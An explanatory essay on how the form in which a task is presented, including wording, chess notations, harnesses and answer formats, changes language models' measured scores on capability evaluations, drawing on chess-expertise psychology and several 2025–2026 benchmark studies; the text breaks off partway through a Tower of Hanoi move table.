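# How a model's task representation shapes the measured results of capability evaluations

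## What a task representation is and where it enters a test

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments and outside researchers run them to judge how useful or dangerous it might be. Most systems tested today are language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to continue a passage. This ability lets them answer questions, write code and, with suitable software, operate a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Its result is usually the percentage of tasks marked correct.

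A test presents a task to a model in some form, such as English sentences, a diagram, a grid of digits or a folder of files, but the model may work on it in a different form. The task representation is the form in which a solver holds a task while solving it. It includes the units, the relations between them, and the kind of problem the solver takes the task to be. Human experts rely heavily on their task representations. Chess masters, for example, remember familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks. Language models can get quite different scores on the same task when it is presented in two forms, even though the correct answer stays the same.

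### What goes into a score

Let s(m, t, r, b) be the rate at which model m solves task t when the tester presents it in representation r and allows a budget b of time, compute and attempts. A published score is an average of s over a set of tasks, usually with r and b fixed. Scores that differ only in m compare models. When two scores differ only in r, any difference beyond chance comes from the task's representation.

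Testers have no standard practice for reporting r and b. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a call for comments from the US standards institute, states that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge. NIST has also published a statistical method for stating how uncertain a score is, with data from 22 models on three benchmarks. Such error bars are useful, but if every run used the same wording, they don't show how much the score would change with different wording.

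CORE-Bench shows how much a result can depend on the test conditions. In its hardest version, described on the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, a model gets the code behind a published scientific paper and has to install what the code needs, run it, and answer questions about the results. A language model can't do this by itself because it only produces text. It needs a harness, the software that builds its prompts, runs its commands, returns the output and keeps track of what has happened so far. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness.

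The team behind the benchmark had built one standard harness, CORE-Agent, so that it could compare models on equal terms. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, scored 42% in it. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, and it scored 78%. The team tells the story in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post of December 2025, and gives figures for four models in both harnesses:

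| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.1 comes first in one column and last in the other. So the harness affected the models' ranking as well as their scores, and using a standard harness did not put them on equal terms. When the team checked the remaining failures by hand, it found that the automatic marking had rejected valid answers, some because Opus 4.5 had used a slightly different method from the expected one. After the team corrected these errors and dropped one task whose dataset was no longer online, the score rose to 95%.

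The gap can't all be attributed to representation, because a new harness changes the instructions, tools and memory rules at once, and the team says it does not know which of these mattered. One guess is that Anthropic had tuned the newer models to work in Claude Code. Another is that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones.

The reasoning budget also affects scores, though less predictably. On the CORE-Bench Hard leaderboard, the best result for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, is 36% at the high reasoning setting and 18% at the low one. Opus 4.1 did worse with a high setting (42%) than without it (51%). Nearly all of these figures come from a single run, so the difference for Opus 4.1 may be partly noise.

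Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance. It includes better prompts, tools, worked examples and sometimes extra training. Moving Opus 4.5 into Claude Code is one example. Elicitation still matters for newer models. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial-modelling tasks, OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 7.9% in ChatGPT, according to Snorkel AI's page on *Agents' Last Exam*, a separate benchmark.

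### Number scrabble

Evaluation harnesses are messy, but a small game can show the effect of representation in isolation. In number scrabble, two players take turns choosing numbers from 1 to 9, and no number can be chosen twice. The first player to hold three numbers that sum to 15 wins.

Suppose Anna opens with 8 and Ben answers with 3. Anna takes 5, which threatens 8 + 5 + 2, so Ben takes 2. Anna then takes 6, and Ben has lost, because she can finish with 1 (8 + 6 + 1) or 4 (5 + 6 + 4) and he can take only one of them. A player who is adding in his head may well not foresee this.

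There are exactly eight ways to make 15 from three different numbers between 1 and 9, and sorting them by their smallest member finds them all. With 1 as the smallest, the other two must sum to 14, which gives 5 + 9 and 6 + 8. With 2 they must sum to 13: 4 + 9, 5 + 8 or 6 + 7. With 3 they must sum to 12, so 4 + 8 or 5 + 7, and with 4 the only pair is 5 + 6. From 5 upwards even the lowest triple, 5 + 6 + 7, comes to 18. Now write the nine numbers in a magic square:

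| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

The rows are 2 + 7 + 6, 9 + 5 + 1 and 4 + 3 + 8. The columns are 2 + 9 + 4, 7 + 5 + 3 and 6 + 1 + 8, and the diagonals are 2 + 5 + 8 and 6 + 5 + 4. These are the eight triples, each appearing once. Taking a number is the same as marking a square, and three numbers that sum to 15 are three marks in a line, so the game is noughts and crosses. Anna holds the centre and the two right-hand corners with two lines open, a winning position that most children know.

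Problems like these two, which have the same states, legal moves and solutions but a different story or notation, are called isomorphs. The example goes back to *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), in which Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described the game with nine playing cards. He used it to support the claim that solving a problem means representing it so that the solution becomes transparent, though he allowed that this might be an exaggeration. The claim is close to the truth for number scrabble, since anyone who has the square and knows noughts and crosses has very little left to work out.

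If a tester prints the square alongside the rules, scores will probably rise, but she has then done part of the solver's work. That is harmless if she wants to know how well a model looks ahead in a simple game, but not if she wants to know whether it can find a good representation for an unfamiliar problem, because she has already supplied one.

### Given and adopted representation

The given representation is the form in which the tester presents the task, and the adopted representation is the form in which the solver works on it. Someone who hears the rules in terms of numbers and then sketches the square has adopted a different representation from the one given.

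Testing the effect of the given representation is fairly simple in principle. The tester takes a hundred positions, presents each as two lists of numbers and again as a marked grid, keeps everything else constant, and compares the scores. A difference means the given form affects performance. She cannot infer from it what the model did with either form, because a model may turn a grid into lists of coordinates, just as a person may turn lists into a grid.

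She has to infer the adopted representation. Van Duijn and colleagues sort evidence about a model's inner workings into behavioural, representational and mechanistic kinds, and number scrabble can illustrate each.

A model's behaviour can give evidence of how it represents a task. If every number x becomes 10 − x, the magic square turns through 180 degrees and the game stays the same, so Anna's 8, 5 and 6 become 2, 5 and 4. A solver who sees lines on a grid should find both versions about equally easy, whereas one who adds numbers might find one of them harder. But equal scores would not prove that the solver uses a grid, because a program that checked every possible continuation would also treat the two versions alike. A model's written notes can help too, and drawing the square before moving is a good clue that it uses the grid. Still, van Duijn and colleagues regard models' reports about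 themselves as weak evidence.

To gather representational evidence, researchers record a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, and train a small classifier to predict a property from them, such as which player occupies the centre square. Success is evidence that the activations contain this information, but a powerful classifier may have learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. Even if the information is there, the model may never use it.

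Researchers can address the second caution with mechanistic evidence, by changing a model's activations and checking whether its behaviour changes too. Van Duijn and colleagues cite board-game experiments in which editing a model's internal record of the board changed the moves it made. This is the strongest kind of evidence available, but it is scarce because it requires access to a model's weights, which restricts most of the work to small models and narrow tasks. According to the textbook, there is hardly any for models working inside a harness. Claims about which task representation a leading commercial model has adopted therefore rest mostly on its behaviour.

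### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced a version of this problem with infants and animals, who also cannot explain what they know. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Chaz Firestone borrows their solution, which is to distinguish competence from performance. Competence is the knowledge or capacity a system has, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion, under particular constraints. The distinction comes from Noam Chomsky's linguistics. For example, a native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip, but she still knows how to conjugate the verb.

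Babies drop their toys as if they expected nothing to happen, but they also have poor control of their hands, so this may not mean that they know nothing about gravity. When experimenters instead showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, they stared longer at the floating ones. The test that relied on their hands had understated their knowledge of gravity. Removing an obstacle does not always reveal a hidden capacity. In another of Firestone's examples, researchers raised a chimpanzee among people and taught him sign language, because chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English. He picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more reasonable to conclude that he lacked the capacity for language.

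*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) describes language model cases in both directions. In one, Lakretz and colleagues had concluded that models like GPT-2 were fundamentally worse than people at sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. But their human subjects had received instructions, examples and feedback, while GPT-2 had received none of these. When Lampinen gave language models a context comparable to the human training, they did better than the people, even on the hardest sentences. So the first comparison had understated what language models could do.

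The opposite error is to overstate a model's ability, as Millière thinks happened with the false-belief test, a standard task in child psychology. A boy puts chocolate in one cupboard, someone moves it while he is out, and the child being tested has to say where the boy will look for it. Kosinski reported in 2023 that GPT-3 passed such tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman then made small changes to the stories that kept the basic demand the same, and the model failed. On Millière's reading, the original success did not prove that the model could reason about beliefs. The pattern does not depend on GPT-3, which is long obsolete.

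The success Lampinen reports under better conditions is hard to explain away unless the added examples gave too much help. The failure Ullman reports under altered conditions is easier to explain away, because it could have a trivial cause, such as an ambiguous sentence in the new story. Failure on one altered version is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a competence. Failure on several versions, altered in different ways, would be much better evidence.

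### Where the representation enters

A tester makes several choices before scoring a model, starting with the wording, and each can change the problem the model works on. "Choose numbers that sum to 15" and "collect three cards to make a book" describe the same game, but only the first sounds like arithmetic. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a child can likewise fail a false-belief test because she did not understand the question.

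Notation and modality are the next choice. A number can appear as digits, Roman numerals, spelled-out words or a picture. A language model receives text in pieces called tokens, and two notations that a person reads equally easily can break into very different tokens. A photograph may also be a different input for a person and a machine, as Firestone observes, because human vision is sharp only at the centre of the gaze, while a machine may get every part of the image in equal detail.

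The required answer format is easy to overlook because it comes at the end. Image classifiers became notorious for labeling meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. But they had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer "black and white bars on a swirl". When Zhou and Firestone put people under the same restriction, the participants' choices agreed with the classifiers' more often than chance would predict. Language models face the same obstacle when a test requires a format they have not learned. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to produce the required reply even when it assigns the highest probability to the correct completion.

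In tasks with many steps, the harness controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. Suppose a model works out the magic square on its first turn and writes it down. If the harness passes along the full record, the model can treat the rest of the game as noughts and crosses. If it passes only the current position, the model has to work out the square again at every move or go back to adding numbers, and its score may drop although its ability has not changed.

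Finally, a task representation includes what the model takes the goal to be. Number scrabble, like noughts and crosses, is a draw when both sides play well. A model that plays safely for the draw will score badly if the marking rule counts only wins, as will one that takes risks to win if the rule counts losses. Image classifiers had a similar problem with a picture of a cat with elephant skin. People call it a cat, but most of the networks in the studies that Firestone reviews answered "elephant". Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on images in which texture did not indicate the category, and these networks used shape and answered "cat". The experiment shows that such networks can learn to use shape, but because the training changed the networks, it doesn't show whether the original ones could have used shape if the task had been presented differently.

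## Chess positions, seen by masters and by language models

Much of what psychologists know about expert task representations comes from chess. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and strong chess player, asked players ranging from grandmasters to club players to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves, but they did not consider many more moves than the others or look much further ahead. In a second experiment, de Groot showed players a position from an unfamiliar game for 2 to 15 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct it. The masters placed nearly every piece correctly, while the club players placed about half. De Groot published this work in Dutch in 1946 and in English in 1965 as *Thought and Choice in Chess*.

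### Chunks and templates

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether masters simply have better memories. They gave a master, a good club player and a beginner five seconds each to look at a board. When the position came from the middle of a real game, with about two dozen pieces, the master put back about 16 pieces correctly, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, all three players recalled only three or four, so the master's advantage depended on how the pieces were arranged.

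Chase and Simon thought that the master remembered pieces in groups, or chunks, and they used pauses to find where one chunk ended and the next began. They first had each player copy a position that stayed in view on a second board. The player would look at the position, place a few pieces and look again. Pieces placed after a single glance usually followed one another within two seconds, whereas pauses that included a new glance were usually longer. The recall task had no glances to watch, so Chase and Simon treated any pause of more than two seconds as the start of a new chunk.

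The chunks they found made sense as chess. A typical one is a castled king with the pawns in front of it. Pieces placed consecutively within a chunk tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour, while pieces placed just before and after a long pause had hardly more of these links than chance would predict. The pauses are more informative behavioural evidence about a player's representation than the number of pieces recalled, because they help show which pieces the player grouped together.

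According to the chunking theory that Chase and Simon built on these results, a player learns thousands of such groups over years of play, stores them in long-term memory, and recognises them on the board. Short-term memory holds only a few items, but each item can be a label for several pieces. A beginner can hold about as many items, but each is a single piece or a pair. On a random board the master recognises almost nothing, so he too has to remember pieces one by one. Chunks also help a player choose a move, because a player who recognises a pattern can often recall what to do about it. This would explain how de Groot's grandmasters found better moves without searching much more, though an expert who sees a familiar pattern can also miss a better move.

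Estimates of how many chunks a master holds come from computer simulations. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated 10,000 to 100,000 in 1973, and 50,000 became the usual figure. Later simulations by Fernand Gobet and Simon used as many as 300,000. The number depends on what counts as a separate chunk, so it is better to treat it as a property of the simulation than as a count of the chunks in a master's memory.

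Two findings were hard to explain with the original theory. Masters still remembered a position quite well after doing an unrelated task, which should have pushed the labels out of short-term memory. They could also recall several boards shown one after another, which should have needed more labels than short-term memory can hold. Gobet and Simon's template theory (1996) explains both by proposing that chunks a player sees very often grow into templates, which have a fixed core of perhaps a dozen pieces and open slots for details that vary. A template for a common opening might fix the central pawns and leave a slot for the square of one bishop. In CHREST, the computer model that implements the theory, learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, but filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second. A master can therefore store much of a position in long-term memory in a five-second look.

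Gobet and Simon repeated the 1973 experiments with a computer display and published the results in 1998. They confirmed the two-second limit, but their masters' chunks were much larger than those of the 1973 master. One possible reason is that the earlier players had to pick up real pieces and could hold only a few in one hand at a time. If so, the way players gave their answers limited the size of the chunks that Chase and Simon could measure.

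The result for random boards also needed correcting. In 1996 Gobet and Simon reviewed about a dozen experiments and found that strong players usually remember slightly more of a random position than weak ones. Chase and Simon tested one master and could easily have missed such a small advantage. Chunking theory can explain it, because a random board will contain a few familiar patterns by chance, such as two pawns side by side, and a player who knows more patterns will find more of them. A simulation with more stored chunks also recalls more of a random board.

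Gobet and Simon also tried a subtler change, showing players mirror images of game positions. The reflected pieces kept nearly all their relations to one another, yet recall got worse. Gobet and Simon concluded that a chunk is a pattern in a particular place on the board, so a king and its pawns on the right-hand side are a different chunk from the same group on the left. A master's representation is therefore partly tied to the way boards usually look.

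Bennett and Gobet (2025), in *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts*, trace how chunking theory led to CHREST and then to CogAct, their own model of how people form concepts. They criticise a version of CHREST that sorted chess openings into types because it relied on rules its programmers had written specially for chess, including one that directed attention to pieces under attack. The programmers had therefore supplied some of the expertise themselves, so the program's success can't fully explain how a player acquires it. Bennett and Gobet designed CogAct to learn from raw chess, music and literature instead.

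### Chess as text

Most chess tests of language models present the position as text. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes the main notations. Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) records a single position. It lists the board row by row from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's and digits for runs of empty squares, then adds details such as whose turn it is. Portable Game Notation (PGN) records the moves of the game, so a reader has to replay them to see where the pieces are.

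There are also two common ways to write a move. Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN) names the piece and the square it goes to. The Universal Chess Interface (UCI) format, which chess programs use, gives the starting and final squares. The table shows all four formats for the Ruy López, a common opening, just before White's third move.

| Notation | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| FEN | the position | `r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3` |
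| PGN | the moves so far | `1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6` |
| SAN | White's next move | `Bb5` |
| UCI | the same move | `f1b5` |

Each notation makes some facts easy to find and others hard. To see from the FEN string that Black has a knight on c6, a reader has to find the third row and count two empty squares. Two vertically adjacent squares can be nine characters apart in the string. The SAN move `Bb5` omits the starting square, so the reader has to know which bishop can get there, while the same move in coordinate notation, `f1b5`, includes the starting square but omits the type of piece.

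Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, compared three ways of showing the board. They had models play whole games as Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. At each turn the model could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move, and it received no record of earlier moves. The score is the number of points earned as a percentage of games played, with 1 point for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The researchers varied the conditions for two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, both at their low reasoning setting.

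| Condition | o4-mini | Grok 3 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Board in Unicode chess symbols (standard) | 73.3% | 61.7% |
| Board as a grid of ASCII characters | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Board as a FEN string | 95.0% | 63.3% |
| Board and legal moves already in the prompt | 96.7% | 71.7% |
| No list of legal moves available | 86.7% | 36.7% |

OpenAI's o4-mini did best with FEN, which most people would find the hardest of the three formats to read, and worst with the Unicode chess symbols. Chance would not easily produce the gap of almost 22 points between these two formats with 30 games per condition, but the difference between ASCII and FEN is only two games. The three results for xAI's Grok 3 Mini are within half a game of one another, though with so few games a real difference of 20 points could have gone unnoticed.

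It is also unclear whether o4-mini read the board better in FEN. The reasoning models in the main experiment almost never lost by checkmate; they lost points through draws and failures to follow the instructions, such as asking for an action that does not exist. Putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt helped o4-mini about as much as changing to FEN did, so part of its trouble may have been with requesting information from the harness. Without the list of legal moves, o4-mini's score rose by 13 points and Grok 3 Mini's fell by 25 (last row of the table).

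Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used reinforcement learning to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, on chess puzzles in different notations. A separate chess program rewarded better moves. Both models reached about the same accuracy whether the position was given in FEN, PGN or both. The notation for moves mattered much more, since the models learned reasonably well with SAN and much worse with UCI. They learned nothing useful without a list of legal moves in the prompt.

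In a separate test, Hwang and colleagues gave several Qwen and Llama models a FEN string and between one and five moves, and asked for the FEN string of the resulting position. Every model scored 0%. These models had not had the chess training, and writing a perfect FEN string is hard, but the result suggests that they had little grasp of the board in any notation. This makes it doubtful that the first result arose because the trained models could work out the position equally well from either notation. They may have relied mostly on the list of legal moves.

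That possibility also affects the comparison between SAN and UCI. Hwang and colleagues suggest that SAN works better because it is far more common in training text. But SAN also marks captures with "x", checks with a plus sign and checkmate with a hash sign, and the lists in their sample prompts include these marks. One list contains `Qg7#`, so anyone who knows the symbol can find the mate without looking at the board. Plain UCI has no such marks. A fair comparison would remove them from SAN or add equivalents to UCI.

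Some larger models write fewer illegal moves in UCI than in SAN. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked OpenAI models to write each chosen move in both notations. Over 1,500 positions, GPT-3.5 gave an illegal move 74.7% of the time in SAN and 80.3% in UCI. GPT-4o had fewer illegal moves in UCI, with 41.5% in SAN and 36.7% in UCI, as did GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, with 33.8% and 29.7%. The researchers collected these answers in September and October 2025. Each reply contained both versions of the move, so the test measures how models write a move down and can't show whether thinking in one notation leads to better chess.

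People seem to cope well with a change of notation, at least on a simple task. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in which experts and novices had to detect checks on a board that used either the usual piece symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed both groups down, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

### The same position, turned round

Hu and colleagues used another comparison, which doesn't require judging which notation is natural. They changed a position in a way that preserves or reverses its value, then checked whether a model's evaluation changed accordingly. In a colour swap, for example, White and Black exchange everything, including whose turn it is to move. Let E(P) be the evaluation of position P from White's side, measured in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so that +100 means White is about a pawn better off. If P′ is the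 swapped position, E(P′) should equal −E(P), and the model's inconsistency is |E(P) + E(P′)|.

They also reflected positions from left to right, as Gobet and Simon had done in experiments with people, and compared each FEN string with an English description that listed every piece and its square. Each test had 500 pairs. They tested six models in late November 2025, and the table gives the average inconsistency in centipawns.

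| Model | Colour swap | Mirror image | FEN or English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 217 | 181 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 199 | 196 | 62 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 368 | 95 | 36 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 254 | 235 | 121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 777 | 747 | 261 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 786 | 517 | 476 |

An inconsistency of 200 centipawns is large, since a model can rate a position as level in one form and two pawns better for one side in the other. The averages slightly understate the inconsistency, because they leave out pairs in which a model refused to answer or claimed a forced checkmate. Kimi K2 Turbo, which has the best mirror result, left 109 of its 500 mirror pairs unanswered.

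The last column doesn't allow a fair comparison between translating a position into English and turning it round, because the positions for the English test came from the first moves of real games, while the others came from random play. Translation seems to matter less, but early positions tend to be close to level, and a model that scores every opening near zero will look consistent whether or not it understands the position. The models were also closest to the chess engine's evaluation on these early positions.

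The nearly fourfold spread between models on the colour swap is harder to dismiss, because all the models evaluated the same positions. But the test took only one answer per position, so some of the inconsistency may be variation between repeated calls.

Rotating the board by 180 degrees produced the most striking failures. Rotation changes the value of an ordinary position, because pawns move in only one direction, so Hu and colleagues removed all the pawns first. No model's evaluations of the original and rotated positions were within 300 centipawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often refused to evaluate the rotated board, with 1,367 refusals in total, compared with 355 for the same positions before rotation. In 1,324 of the 1,367 refusals, the stated reason was that the position was illegal or impossible. In 818 cases, it was that one side had more than one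 king, although every board had exactly one white and one black king.

So the models were misreading the string. In an ordinary FEN string, Black's back row comes first and White's last, and in 444 of the 500 rotated positions the white king stood on one of the two rows where Black normally starts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to read FEN in its usual arrangement and make mistakes when the arrangement changes. A master looking at a board would not see a second king, but the parallel with people is otherwise fairly close, since a master's chunks are also tied to particular squares.

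This result also has limitations. Boards without pawns are unusual even before rotation. In 223 of the 500 pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were only approximately equal in value. Five of the six models answered without a reasoning phase. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoned first and still failed on rotation, but it is only one model and differs from the others in many other ways.

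### Familiar and unfamiliar boards

Pleiss and colleagues, whose work first appeared in January 2026, come closest to repeating Chase and Simon's contrast between game positions and random ones. They wanted to know how much of a model's chess is memory and how much carries over to new positions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their training data, so the researchers estimated how familiar a position would be from a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players. They made three sets of 500 positions:

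- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in the database. They all come from well-known openings.
- Intermediate positions come from ten random legal moves by each side, starting from the usual arrangement. None is in the database, but most still look somewhat like an opening.
- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a FEN string and had to name the best move, with a short explanation. The researchers used a chess engine to measure how many centipawns the move lost compared with the best one, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000 centipawns. The table gives the percentage of illegal moves. The GPT figures are from September and October 2025 and use moves written in UCI, while the other two rows are from March 2026 and use SAN.

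| Model | Familiar | Intermediate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Move quality fell in the same order. Gemini 3 Flash lost an average of 14 centipawns on familiar positions, 207 on intermediate ones and 729 on random ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 35, 434 and 830. Even when the researchers excluded illegal moves, the GPT models without much reasoning did no better on random boards than a program that picks legal moves at random.

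Pleiss and colleagues put most weight on the illegal moves. They argue that finding a good move on a strange board may be hard for anyone, but the rules are the same on every board, so a player who has learned them should become slower on unfamiliar positions without making more illegal moves. The argument is reasonable, but their own breakdown of the results weakens it considerably.

A chess player whose king is under attack is in check and must deal with the attack at once, which makes most ordinary moves illegal. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. For GPT-5 with moderate reasoning, checks account for nearly the whole effect. It made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random positions with a check and in only 0.9% of those without one. Other models did worse on random boards even without a check. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves,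 for instance, rose from 32.7% on intermediate positions to 51.7% on random ones.

Cut-off replies also raised Claude Opus 4.6's measured rate of illegal moves. The prompt asked only for a short structured answer, and the researchers set a limit of 1,024 tokens, which was more than enough for that. On 200 of the 500 random boards, the model wrote out its reasoning first and hit the limit, and nearly all of these replies were counted as illegal moves. Excluding the 200 replies lowers its illegal-move rate on random boards from 72.0% to 54.3%. The model did break the instructions, but a cut-off reply is weak evidence that it does not know the rules of chess.

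Moving from minimal to moderate reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss by 77% on familiar positions and 65% on random ones. With moderate reasoning, it used about 3,400 tokens on a familiar position and 17,000 on a random one. The loss on random boards was 16 times the loss on familiar ones with minimal reasoning and 25 times with moderate reasoning, which Pleiss and colleagues take as a sign that reasoning mainly makes better use of what a model has memorised. The ratio is a poor guide here, since it grew because the loss on familiar positions had become very small, at about 12 centipawns. The difference between the two losses shrank from roughly 800 centipawns to fewer than 300.

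Results from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained through self-play without human games, give another reason to distrust the ratio. With two seconds per position, it made no illegal moves, but its average loss varied from 4 to 54 centipawns across the three sets, a factor of almost 14. Unfamiliarity may explain some of this variation, since self-play also starts from the normal arrangement, but the results suggest that the sets differ in difficulty as well as novelty.

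Newer models still have a lot of trouble with chess. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, gave nine models 559 puzzles from Lichess, with the board in FEN and a list of legal moves. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move in the solution. In the October 2026 results, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 55.4%, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor 31.9%, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 31.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite 26.3%. The older GPT-4o Mini solved 5.8%. The researchers chose models partly for their low cost, so the figures don't show what the most capable models at the time could do.

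The main aim was to see how much improving the prompts would help. Programs searched automatically for new instructions and worked examples while the board notation stayed the same. The best resulting prompt raised Flash Lite to 33.9%, ahead of both Luna and Muse Spark. One set of worked examples lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%. Changing the prompt altered the ranking, as changing the coding harness did in CORE-Bench. When three of the models played short games against an engine, the better puzzle prompts did not clearly improve the average quality of their moves.

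### What random boards can show about a model

Chase and Simon's experiment measured something different from Pleiss and colleagues' test of language models, which limits the comparison between the models and a chess master who does well on real positions but badly on random ones. The master had to remember a board after seeing it for five seconds, not choose a move, and he struggled with random boards because short-term memory holds only a few items. If the random board had stayed in front of him, he could presumably have found a legal move easily, although Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions.

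The FEN string stays in a model's context (the text it can draw on while it produces an answer) instead of disappearing after five seconds. A recall test would therefore only require the model to copy the string. A model may still use its context poorly. The models in Hu and colleagues' study reported extra kings while the full position was available to them. They misread the board, whereas a master reads a random board correctly and then forgets it.

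Researchers also can't use pauses to find the edges of a model's chunks, as they can with a player's, because the delay between two tokens depends largely on the computer. A model's notes, such as the shorthand that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, may give some hints about its units. Otherwise researchers have to look inside the network. Lesort and colleagues mention work by Karvonen, who used probes to study how models trained on chess transcripts represent the board. That work falls far short of showing which groups of pieces a commercial model treats as a unit.

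When a model does worse on random boards, at least three explanations are possible besides the difficulty of the positions. The model may lack patterns that would suggest a good move, which is the explanation closest to chunking theory. It may have seen too little varied chess in training to learn the general rules, and may have learned only which moves usually follow in ordinary games. Or the notation may make the position harder to process. Pleiss and colleagues note that familiar FEN strings may break into common tokens while unusual ones break into small fragments, but they did not test any other way of presenting the board.

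They argue that nobody can fully separate novelty from difficulty in chess, because a position unlike any human game will also differ in its structure. That seems too pessimistic, since testers could avoid much of the problem by taking well-known positions in which both sides have already castled and reflecting them from left to right. Every legal move then has a counterpart, and the number of pieces, the checks and the value of the position stay the same. The mirrored positions will be rare or absent in game databases, because kings castle on the right far more often than on the left, and castling on the left puts the king and rook on different squares from the mirrored ones. Hu and colleagues used reflections, but of positions from random play, which were already unfamiliar.

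The tester would present each original and its reflection twice, once in FEN and once as a list of pieces and squares. For each version she would ask the model in separate sessions to say what stands on every square, to list the legal moves and to choose the best one. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What should happen on the mirrored boards |
|---|---|
| Random boards are simply harder | No drop, because the difficulty is the same |
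| FEN is awkward | The model misplaces pieces in FEN but not in the list |
| The model has not learned the rules generally | It places the pieces correctly but lists illegal moves, in both notations |
| The model lacks familiar patterns | It gets the pieces and the legal moves right but chooses worse moves |

More than one of these could be true of the same model. People could also take the test, which would provide the human comparison that Pleiss and colleagues lack.

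Even this control would not show how much the missing patterns result from missing training data. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of an open model, one on ordinary games and the other on an equal number of games that include mirrored ones, and then test both on new mirrored boards and random boards. If the second copy did better than the first only on the mirrored boards, it would have learned more patterns. If it also did better on the random boards, it would have learned something more general about chess from the varied data.

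## The Tower of Hanoi in different versions

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The disks start on the left peg, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the stack to the right peg. She may move only one disk at a time, from the top of one stack to the top of another, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

Unlike chess, the Tower of Hanoi requires almost no background knowledge. *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988), a survey of psychological research, calls such tasks "knowledge-lean" because the instructions contain everything a solver needs. The puzzle is also easy to retell with a different story, and psychologists have measured how much longer people take on some versions than on others. In 2025 it became central to a dispute about whether language models can reason, and much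 of the dispute concerned the format in which the models had to answer.

### The solution and its length

To move N disks from the left peg to the right, a player can move the N − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the right peg, and then move the smaller disks on top of it. Moving the smaller disks is the same puzzle with one disk fewer, so she can apply the same method to it, and so on down to a single disk. A method that uses itself in this way is recursive. With three disks, numbered from 1 for the smallest, it gives seven moves:

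| Move | Disk | From | To | Left peg | Middle peg | Right peg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | left | right | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | left | middle | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | right | middle | 3 | 2, 1 | |
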